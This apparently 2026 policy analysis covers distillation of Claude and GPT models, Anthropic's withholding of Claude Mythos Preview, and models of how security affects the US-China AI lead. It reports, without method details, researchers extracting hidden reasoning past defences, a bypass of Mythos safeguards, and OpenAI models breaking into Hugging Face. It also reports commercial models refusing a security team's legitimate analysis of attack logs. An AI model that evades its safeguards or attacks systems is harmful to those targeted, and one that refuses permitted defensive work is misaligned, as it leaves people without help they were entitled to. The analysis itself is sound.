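Anthropic reported on 12 October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens from Claude than before. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company achieves this by restricting the movement of reasoning data between accounts and running a two-stage classifier that recognises and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It also bans persistent offenders, caps their usage and bills them for blocked requests. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a distillation campaign.

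KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* cautions that Anthropic took these measurements itself, without an independent audit, and only on its own platform. The figure also leaves out campaigns that Anthropic has not detected, and those that have adapted best to the new defences are the most likely to be missing. Because it covers only reasoning tokens, it does not show whether rivals collect fewer ordinary answers or use Claude less as a grader.

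OpenAI measured how often attacks succeed. It used six AI models as attackers, which adapted their attempts to the system's responses.

| What the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI saw 16,000 attempts in July. If each was one request, they would have yielded about 8,600 traces at the old success rate of 54 per cent, but only about 140 at 0.9 per cent, the higher of the two remaining rates. At the lower rate of 0.9 per cent, a distiller who wanted a million traces would need more than 100 million attempts and would have to keep opening accounts as OpenAI closed them. The company says it now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

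These rates apply only to attacks devised by six models, and people may devise others. In early July, independent researchers obtained hidden reasoning from the systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google despite the companies' defences. They could no longer do so after the companies acknowledged their report.

#### What the defences cost

Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Some customers had to adapt their software to the new rules on reasoning data. By Anthropic's measurement, the classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate use, which could still mean up to 1,000 requests in every million. Since 24 September the company has charged for some requests it blocks, so a customer flagged by mistake may be charged for a refused request.

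The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers to make the data they collect less useful. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing it, which arguably harms them more than a refusal would.

Privacy limits the defences as well. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services, and CNAS notes that Amazon promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the models' developers, so a developer may see little of how its model is used there. A distiller can also spread its requests over several providers so that none of them sees the whole campaign. CNAS wants the US government to confirm that companies may share warning signs, such as account and network details, without breaking antitrust or communications law. OpenAI already shares some of these signs with other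 providers and says its next step is to bring models hosted by partners up to the standard of its own service.

### Where the distillers went

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's defences led Chinese developers to distil OpenAI's models instead. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. According to IBTimes UK's summary, The Information's sources said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. Neither the Chinese companies nor OpenAI had confirmed this.

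The 54 per cent success rate against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards fits the idea that Anthropic's stricter rules pushed distillers towards OpenAI, but the timing fits only in part. Anthropic has applied those rules to new accounts since 31 August, well after the July campaign against OpenAI began, and OpenAI saw a marked rise in such activity over the summer. Distillers were evidently already using both companies' models and may simply have started using OpenAI's more.

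If distillers can change teachers this easily, the weakest provider's defences limit how much the others' can achieve. The agencies list Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies have used, so a distiller locked out of Claude and GPT could still use one of those, though perhaps as a weaker teacher. CNAS adds that once one Chinese company has trained on an American model and released its own, other Chinese companies can freely distil from the released model.

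It is too early to tell whether Chinese model development has slowed. The delay to Z.ai's next flagship is weak evidence that the safeguards are working, because the November chip rule came at almost the same time and could have caused it instead. Companies can also keep training on traces they collected before October, so any effect of Anthropic's measures would first appear in models released in 2027.

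### How much distillation matters

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. CNAS also considers it strategically important, arguing that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into it without a benefit. It cites a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts. It also notes that China has few firms selling expert-made training data, which suggests that Chinese developers get such data another way.

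The companies' effort shows that they expect a benefit, but not necessarily a large one. The agencies themselves say that the companies keep costs down by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. Lambert describes access to American models as a cheap substitute for chips, which Chinese developers struggle to get. On that view, even a modest improvement would justify the effort.

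Lambert assumed that each exchange with Claude came to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens, which puts the February total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, his own team used 20 billion tokens to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open model, and he thought that ten times as much would have been reasonable. The table applies his assumption to each company.

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data |
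|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.1–0.2 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 2–4 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 7–16 |

MiniMax collected ample data to fine-tune a model, and Lambert agrees that the total could meaningfully improve a model's later training, though he considers DeepSeek's share negligible for its next model. CNAS draws a stronger conclusion from the same estimate, saying that even a third of the tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning data, about 6.4 billion tokens, by orders of magnitude. A third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The three companies also took unequal shares, and DeepSeek's comes to at most 60 per cent of R1's fine-tuning data.

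These are only the campaigns that Anthropic detected on its own models, and CNAS is probably right that the true volume is far larger. Distillation may need that much data to help a lot. Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on the later stages of model training at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, said in December that adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data quickly produces a large gain, according to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026). That amount, for a single model, is several times the total in Lambert's estimate.

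#### The limits of imitation

Lambert's main reason for doubt is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the compute for this goes to generating the student model's own attempts, which no teacher model can supply. A company without the chips to generate them cannot compensate by buying more answers from Claude.

CNAS's point about grading is a partial reply. A teacher model cannot make the student's attempts for it but can grade them, and for long tasks with no simple check, a good grader may be what the student's developer lacks most. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading. Lambert thinks DeepSeek was probably only experimenting, because access spread over so many accounts would be poorly suited to a live training run. If companies learn to use American models as graders on a large scale, distillation will matter more than he thinks,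 and hiding the models' reasoning will do little to prevent it.

Some of the abilities that distillers most want may also transfer badly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 fell far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking in joint tests by Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It did so even though its safeguards did not block such work, although it beat every other open-weight model. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude, the training did not bring it close to Claude's level at hacking, possibly because Claude's refusals left few examples to copy.

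ByteDance is the closest available comparison to the six companies that the agencies accuse. It is not among them, and its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told staff in July that it would not rely on distillation even if that meant falling behind for a time. Zhu's explanation resembles the argument about tacit knowledge in weapons. He says a team that trains on distilled data sees its model improve but can no longer tell whether its own earlier training was any good, so it never learns how to do better. He also expects the gains from distillation to shrink, because future models may do more of their reasoning in a form that people cannot read. ByteDance has an obvious interest in presenting itself this way, but Zhu agrees that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within months and concedes that his company is clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

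CNAS admits that nobody outside the Chinese companies can directly measure how much they gain from distillation. Doing so would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and outside analysts have neither the model nor the data. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles, and distillation would produce this pattern, but so would concentrating on skills that customers pay for. Lambert doubts that the effect can easily be expressed in months.

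His view fits the evidence better than the agencies' does. Distillation probably gives a company a quick gain in a particular skill, such as tool use, that it has not yet built its own training for. It does not explain R1 well, and it does not replace reinforcement learning. Cutting it off should therefore slow companies such as MiniMax more than DeepSeek, and most of them less than the word "core" implies.

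Lambert also thought distillation would be almost impossible to stop completely while companies sell access to their models through APIs, which let customers' software use a model. A company that considered the risk extreme could offer a model only inside its own products, but he expected no leading company to give up API access soon. About six weeks later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public.

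## Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the risk of misuse, but the decision also kept the model's outputs from most rivals. The model can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to it for defensive work only, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

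### Who had access

Glasswing had twelve launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. Its terms excluded companies controlled from China or Russia, and independent security researchers got no access. Google, a direct competitor of Anthropic, was also a launch partner, so at least one rival could use the model.

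The dates below come from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on countries that depend on foreign AI.

| Date (2026) | Change in access |
|---|---|
| March | Launch partners start using the model |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing |
| 19 May | IBM joins |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries join |
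| 12 June | The US government requires licences for foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government exempts certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence rule for Mythos |
| 1 July | Foreign customers regain access to Fable, with tighter safeguards |

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. In June it began selling Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking, and reserved Mythos 5, a version without them, for vetted organisations, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Ordinary customers therefore waited about two months for a comparable model, and only the safeguards kept them from using its hacking abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the government reportedly acted on 12 June because someone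 had found a way around the safeguards.

### What the partners did with the time

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used the public record of software flaws to measure the effect of access. The record normally gives each disclosed flaw an identifier and a publication date, and often names whoever found it. He counted the flaws disclosed each month from October 2025 to September 2026 at 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM). He compared them with 267 Chinese firms, which could never use the model. The comparison assumes that disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Glasswing.

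Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120 per cent, or roughly 36 more flaws per firm per month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the firms were not just clearing out old reports. When Mosk ran the same test on a made-up launch a year earlier, he found no effect.

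Measured against 26 large firms outside China that did not join at the launch, the increase was only about 40 per cent, with weaker statistical evidence. That comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have joined in June. The effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, so the shorter period may explain much of the difference between the two estimates.

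It is less clear how much of the increase came from Mythos. The firms' own teams went from about four credited finds per firm per month to 32, but those finds account for only a third of the increase, or two fifths on a looser count. Reports from outsiders, who could not use Mythos, roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of them were probably using public models, which also improved that spring. Mosk adjusted for the firms' access to Anthropic's public models from February and still found an effect, but that does not explain why outsiders reported so much more.

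Finding more flaws helps only if it leaves fewer for attackers, and the evidence for that is weak so far. The share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent. But the number exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month across all 13 firms. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. Zero-days, flaws that attackers are already using when they become public, continued at about four a month. Mosk expects any drop in zero-days to come later, since attackers had prepared most of those used between April and September before the launch. With so few cases, he could rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

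The partners were also finding flaws much faster than they disclosed them. Anthropic said they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, whereas Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take almost two years, although Anthropic's figure may cover more organisations than the 13 he studied. He found no sign that firms took longer to fix the flaws they disclosed, but he could not observe undisclosed flaws or whether users had installed the fixes.

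Lohn, testifying three weeks after the launch, thought installing fixes was the hard part. Some systems cannot easily be shut down for an update, and attackers can study a published fix to learn how to attack anyone who has not installed it. Some software maintainers had already stopped paying for reports of flaws because they were receiving too many. Lohn suggested that people who find flaws should do more to write and test the fixes, and that companies with many flaws to repair should get more time before those flaws are made public.

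### How soon others matched it

In August, IFP forecast that Chinese organisations would have an equivalent of Mythos Preview by the end of 2026, and concluded that the United States had around four months left to prepare. The March 2027 projection by scaling01 was for general ability. For hacking tasks alone, AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months would put the date between August and November 2026.

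The most useful comparison is ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in some web browsers.

| Model | Date (2026) | ExploitBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 57.2 | Mosk |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 40.7 | Mosk |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 38.1 | Mosk |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June | 21.4 | Mosk |
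| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 78.0 | The Standard, from Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July | 32 | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August | 54.4 | The Standard, from Z.ai |

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which was far ahead at writing attacks but about level at finding flaws. Anthropic had withheld a different model, Mythos Preview, in April, and four months later GLM-5.3 came within three points of it on Z.ai's own figures. Nobody had independently verified those figures when Z.ai published them, and different testers may have run the benchmark differently. However, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that at the end of September Anthropic claimed GLM-5.3 had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos, and weak safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial reason to call an open-weight competitor dangerous, but in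 making the claim it also conceded that its own lead in hacking had shrunk.

Other tests give a less clear picture. In June researchers found that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding bugs when given extra prompting, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. Matching Mythos on long attacks is harder. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April and finished three of ten attempts. On what appears to be the same simulation in July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once. By then the leading American models were averaging 28.5.

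If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3, a Chinese company matched Mythos Preview at hacking within six months of that model's announcement, about three months earlier than IFP expected. The March 2027 projection could still be right about general ability. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its hacking skill from longer and more varied training afterwards. A follower can evidently catch up on one dangerous skill well before it catches up overall.

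These dates provide no evidence that withholding Mythos Preview slowed rivals down. Chinese and open-weight developers took about as long to match it as they had taken to match hacking models that anyone could buy. But one case is not enough to show whether withholding a model slows rivals, partly because Fable 5, a closely related model that rivals could learn from, went on sale in June, and Z.ai is among the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude.

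Withholding the model also did not hide what it could do. Anthropic published an account of the model's hacking abilities on the day of the announcement, and two Chinese companies later presented products as answers to Mythos. One was the security company 360, whose chief executive said such a weapon "can't remain solely in American hands".

### Whom a restriction delays

Withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses this mathematically, using three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and defenders spread across many organisations. While a developer restricts its model, adversaries and defenders can each get a substitute by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through a reseller, building their own or using a foreign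 release.

Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, so that a group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average. His illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. He then adds up how long each group can expect to have a substitute, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate ρ, the total is

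λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

With ρ at 0.35, this gives 2.09 discounted years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, so the restriction leaves adversaries with about two months more use than defenders. This happens whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. Releasing the model would then add more new capability for defenders than for adversaries, if it was equally useful to both.

Release may still be the worse choice. If the model is several times more useful for attack than for defence, adversaries can gain more from it than defenders, even when they would soon have had a substitute. Opportunistic attackers gain the most, because they would otherwise have had nothing. Open weights also cannot be recalled. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent restriction was best in 18 per cent of them, open weights with safeguards in 44 per cent, and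 a period of access for selected defenders followed by open release in 31 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, since he chose the ranges for the assumptions himself. Permanent restriction was best in 8 per cent of cases with narrower ranges and 32 per cent with wider ones.

His formula for a head start applies most directly to Glasswing. Selected defenders benefit only if they finish their protections before adversaries get a substitute. If the restriction never ends, their chance of finishing first is μ / (μ + λ), where μ is the rate at which defenders finish and λ is the adversaries' rate. Suppose adversaries need six months on average, roughly the time GLM-5.3 took to appear. Defenders who average three months would then succeed two-thirds of the time, and those who average a year would succeed one-third of the time. The backlog of unpublished flaws suggests that many of the partners'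 repairs will take longer than three months.

Commey's model treats each group's search for a substitute as independent. That assumption fits theft and resold access, but not the release of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, which becomes available to everyone on the same day. Some groups can still use such a model sooner than others. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, which a state agency can afford but a small hospital probably cannot.

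Defenders also lose time when a developer's safeguards refuse their requests. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team asked commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey cautions that nobody ran a controlled comparison, so this one incident does not show how often such refusals happen.

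### What it cost

Most of Glasswing's first partners were large American companies, so foreign governments and firms had to wait for the June expansion. Ten days later, the US government's order cut off foreign users. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models down worldwide, and companies that had built them into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. The government had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

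Woodward and Rogoyski think such experiences push allies to build or buy alternatives. They compare the situation to satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS despite decades of alliance. Few countries can afford to train a frontier model, so they recommend negotiating guaranteed access, with open-weight models as a fallback. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that basic security failures still cause most successful break-ins. Allies who lacked Mythos in 2026 therefore probably lost less protection than the political reaction suggests, though the loss would grow as the models improve.

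Anthropic's lost revenue is difficult to estimate. The company gave up two months of general sales and promised $100 million in credits, but it raised $65 billion from investors in May, while the model was still restricted. Restricting access can even be profitable. Commey points out that it protects a developer's subscription income and keeps customers dependent, so a company may restrict a model more than the public interest requires.

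Withholding the model also strengthened the motive for theft, as Lohn argued, while Glasswing created more opportunities for it. Around 200 organisations had joined by June, and each was a possible route to the model, as one of Anthropic's contractors had reportedly been in April.

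## How many months protection could add

Nobody has measured how many months any security measure, including defences against distillation, has delayed a rival. The published figures are forecasts, mostly from companies and think tanks that want tighter chip controls, tougher action against distillation, or both. Several of these forecasts give one number for the combined effect of the two policies.

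### The published estimates

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, says the United States could lead China by 12 to 24 months by 2028. The United States would have to stop Chinese companies from smuggling or renting advanced chips and disrupt distillation. Anthropic does not estimate how much each measure would add. In its favourable scenario, China does not match the models that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, so the figure is closest to a forward-looking gap. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it describes and has long campaigned for export controls.

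In August, IFP estimated the present lead at about eight months and the American advantage in compute at about tenfold. It said tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise that advantage to well over a hundredfold, which would add "several months" to the lead. Countering distillation could add about seven more months, and in its best case the lead would be over two years.

Other estimates are vaguer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) projects a lead of years if the United States fully closes off its chips, models and chipmaking tools. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, writes that without distillation the lead might be "far larger than seven months". Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap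 could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

| Source | Interest | Date (2026) | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood | Advocacy group aligned with President Trump | April | "Far larger than seven months" | No distillation |
| Anthropic | Competitor of the Chinese companies | May | 12–24 months by 2028 | Tighter chip controls and less distillation |
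| Council on Foreign Relations | Think tank | Undated | "Years, not months" | Chips, models and chipmaking tools all closed off |
| IFP | Think tank that recommends extending the lead | August | 7 months added | Distillation countered |
| IFP | The same | August | "Several months" added | Tighter chip controls |
| IFP | The same | August | Over 24 months in all | Both, in the best case |
| Khan, in Hindustan Times | Think tank | October | 3–6 months, almost doubled | No distillation |
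| 80,000 Hours | Non-profit concerned with AI risk | December | 13 months in all | No distillation |
| ChinaTalk | Newsletter, argues that America can regulate alone | December | 13–14 months in all | No learning from American companies by any route |

Only the rows about distillation alone are estimates of what security could do by itself. None of the sources gives a figure for the effect of protecting algorithmic insights or model weights.

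### Checking the sums

IFP's figures for the current lead, eight months, and the gain from countering distillation, seven months, add up to 15 months. For the total to exceed 24 months, chip controls would have to add more than nine, which is a large number to describe as "several".

A later IFP estimate, which ChinaTalk describes, suggests how the total came about. It concludes that a sixteenfold American advantage in compute should by itself give a lead of about 13 months. 80,000 Hours adds that distillation closes roughly half of that gap, which is like giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips. These two claims are consistent if each doubling of the compute advantage adds 3.25 months to the lead. RAND's growth figures imply a similar value, since effective compute that grows fifteenfold a year takes about 12 months to grow sixteenfold.

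At 3.25 months per doubling, going from a tenfold to a hundredfold advantage adds 10.8 months. The total then reaches almost 26 months, which agrees with IFP's "over 2 years". The word "several" fits only if distillation continues. If a follower always recovers half of the time it loses from lacking chips through distillation, the new chip controls alone would set it back only 5.4 months. Stopping distillation as well would add the other 5.4 months, so that gain depends on both policies.

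IFP and Anthropic both point out that chip controls also weaken distillation, because a Chinese company with fewer chips trains smaller models, and a small student model gains less from a large teacher model. If that effect is large, chip controls account for more of the total and security for less. Distillation in turn weakens chip controls. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents and found firms using American models' answers to make do with fewer advanced chips.

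#### Where the seven months come from

IFP attributes its seven-month figure for distillation to "a US industry estimate" and does not name the company. The figure cannot have come from Anthropic's May paper, which gives no separate number for distillation. IFP's own later estimate is 6.5 months. ChinaTalk says IFP calibrated that estimate on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and describes the evidence as useful but scarce.

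Hindustan Times reports one experiment of this kind. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. DeepSeek owned both models, so it faced no defences. The result is weak evidence about how much a frontier-sized model would gain if its developer had to work from another company's answers and summaries.

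The agreement among the later estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk rely on IFP. The 6.5 months attributed to distillation equal the whole difference between the 13-month lead that compute implies and the 6.5 months that 80,000 Hours gives as the measured gap. That leaves nothing for published papers, departing staff or Chinese inventions, so either the lead without any spillover would be longer than 13 months, or distillation accounts for less than 6.5. ChinaTalk suspects for this reason that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months. For example, a follower that waits a few months can buy the training data and practice tasks that the leaders bought, at a much lower price.

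The remainder also depends heavily on its inputs. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes that America has only five times as much compute as China, and expects China to be three to six months behind. ChinaTalk thinks that American companies keep finished models to themselves for longer than Chinese companies do, which would add about two months to a measured gap of seven months. The table converts each set of figures at the same rate, 3.25 months per doubling.

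| Figures | Compute advantage | Lead that compute implies | Actual lead | Left for all spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's later estimate | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| ChinaTalk, with unreleased models | 16 times | 13 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| IFP, August | 10 times | 10.8 months | 8 months | 2.8 months |
| AI Futures Project | 5 times | 7.5 months | 3–6 months | 1.5–4.5 months |

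The sources disagree partly because ChinaTalk compares the compute of the two countries' leading companies, while IFP's August figure covers the countries as a whole. Still, the published seven months is at the top of the range that the method supports. With IFP's own August figures, the method leaves less than three months for distillation and all other channels combined. A reasonable estimate is that ending distillation completely would add between two and seven months.

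These calculations compare the actual world with one in which the Chinese companies had never distilled, so they don't show how long the extra months would take to appear. Even if the follower made no further progress, the backward-looking gap could grow by only one month each month. Seven extra months would therefore take at least seven months to build up, and a lead of eight months would take at least 16 months to reach 24.

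### A model of spillover

The model in this part is an illustration. Its inputs are assumptions, chosen to reproduce a gap of eight months. It measures progress in months of the leader's work at its 2026 pace, so the leader gains one month every month. The follower gains 0.3 of a month by its own efforts, plus a spillover in proportion to how far behind it is:

new gap = old gap + 1 − 0.3 − 0.0875 × old gap

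At a gap of eight months, the spillover is 0.0875 × 8 = 0.7. The follower then also gains a full month every month, and the gap stays where it is. In general, the gap settles at

(1 − follower's own speed) / spillover rate.

The spillover grows with the gap because a company has more to copy the further behind it is, and nothing left to copy once it catches up. This was one of Zhang Yiming's reasons for keeping ByteDance away from distillation. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that a Chinese technology blog paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best keep closing the gap and would hardly let ByteDance surpass the leader.

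Sources disagree on whether the real gap is steady. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in May the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and saw the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant. Mahmood takes the regular lag of a few months since early 2025 as a sign that Chinese companies distil each new American model and then release their own. But the regularity is weak evidence of distillation, because the model produces a regular lag whatever the channel, and a constant disadvantage in chips would produce one without any copying.

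The table shows how many months the leader would add to the eight-month gap by closing some of the channels at the same time.

| Reduction in the spillover rate | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Half | 1.9 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 8 |
| All of it | 4.2 | 8.4 | 16.8 | No limit |

Halving the spillover would eventually double the lead, but the leader would gain less than half of the extra eight months in the first year. Stopping leaks only slows the follower's future progress, since it can't take back what has already leaked. The follower would lose 0.35 months of progress per month at first, and less as the gap widens. At this declining rate, the leader would need almost four years to gain seven extra months, the amount IFP expects from ending distillation.

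The start date matters most to a company that wants extra time at a particular moment. If American developers halved the spillover in January 2027, they would add 3.7 months to their lead by March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, compared with 0.7 months if they waited until January 2028. A leader that wants three extra months would have to start about ten months before it needs them.

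By the same test, a leader that had halved the spillover as soon as Anthropic published its forecast would be 12.7 months ahead in January 2028, just inside the forecast range of 12 to 24 months. A leader that had stopped all spillover then would be 22 months ahead, so the upper end would still be out of reach without chip controls. But American companies did not start tightening their defences against distillation until August.

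### Changing the inputs

The measured gap cannot show whether the follower's own speed is 0.3, because a faster follower that learns less from the leader would also settle eight months behind. Each row of the table pairs a different speed with the spillover rate that keeps the gap at eight months. The last two columns show how many months the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped completely.

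| Follower's own speed | Added in a year if half the spillover ends | Added in a year if all of it ends | To catch a stopped leader, spillover unchanged | To catch a stopped leader, no spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 13 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 8 | 9 |

A follower that could do most of the work alone loses little when the leaks close. The compute-based estimates assume such a follower in the long run. Under them, a country with a sixteenth of the leader's chips stays 13 months behind however long the race lasts, provided its chip stock grows as fast as the leader's, so the lead stops growing at 13 months even with perfect secrecy. If the follower's own speed is 0.3, the lead has no such ceiling. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these two assumptions, and the value of protection depends more on which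 is right than on anything else in the model.

In the model, chip controls lower the follower's own speed, while security and secrecy lower the spillover rate. Chip controls could matter a good deal, since 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. If new controls only cut the follower's speed from 0.3 to 0.1, they would add 1.5 months to the lead in a year. Halving the spillover rate instead would add 3.3 months, and doing both would add 5.2. If the lead grew by five months in 2027, that number alone would not show how much each policy had contributed.

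The two columns on a stopped leader bear on what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down, which tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think matters more than its current size. In the model, an eight-month lead lasts longer than eight months after the leader stops, because the follower loses part of its help as it gets closer. If the follower's own speed is 0.3, the lead lasts 13 months, or 17 if the leader halves the spillover on the day it stops. Protection that adds little to a lead in its first months can thus add a good deal to a pause, unless the follower is nearly self-sufficient.

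Holding back finished AI models works in a similar way. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese companies would have models six months older to learn from, so the balance might hardly change. In the model, a six-month delay adds 2.5 months to the true lead after half a year, four after a year, and eventually all six. These figures assume that rivals learn only from what the leader releases, and there was no sign of such an effect in the case of Claude Mythos Preview.

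Security can also slow the leader. If halving the spillover reduces the leader's speed by a tenth, a slowdown Aschenbrenner was willing to accept, the gain after a year falls from 3.3 months to 2.4.

#### Faster progress and a theft

Automated AI research would let the leader make more progress in each month of its lead. Suppose it doubles the leader's pace and leaves the follower's own speed at 0.3. After a year, halving the spillover would have added 5.2 months of progress at the old pace, compared with 3.3 without automation. But the leader would now make that much progress in 2.6 months, so protection would add more to its lead in capability and less in time. If automation doubled everyone's pace, including the speed of copying, the present lead of eight months would shrink to four.

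The spillover rate may also be rising without automation. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* found that with each generation of models, open models take half as long to match the closed model that started the generation. If the same held between the two countries and the spillover rate doubled, the gap would fall towards four months. Halving the rate would then only bring the gap back to eight months.

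A leader can need more than a year of secrecy to recover from a single theft of model weights. Suppose a leader has halved the spillover for a year and is 11.3 months ahead. If a rival steals a one-month-old model and can build on it as if it were its own, the lead falls to one month. With the spillover still halved, the leader needs 14 months to regain an eight-month lead and 26 months to regain an 11.3-month lead. The lasting harm is smaller if the rival cannot continue the stolen model's development.

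### Why the channels do not add up

Estimating the months lost through each leak and adding them together would be a mistake, because several leaks can deliver the same thing. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data and those that derive from the United States. The second group includes smuggled compute, distillation, practice tasks bought from American suppliers, spies, researchers who return home, and the use of American models as research assistants. A method that a returning researcher describes may also be visible in a released model's behaviour and appear in a paper six months later. Closing one of those three routes then delays the follower only until the next one opens.

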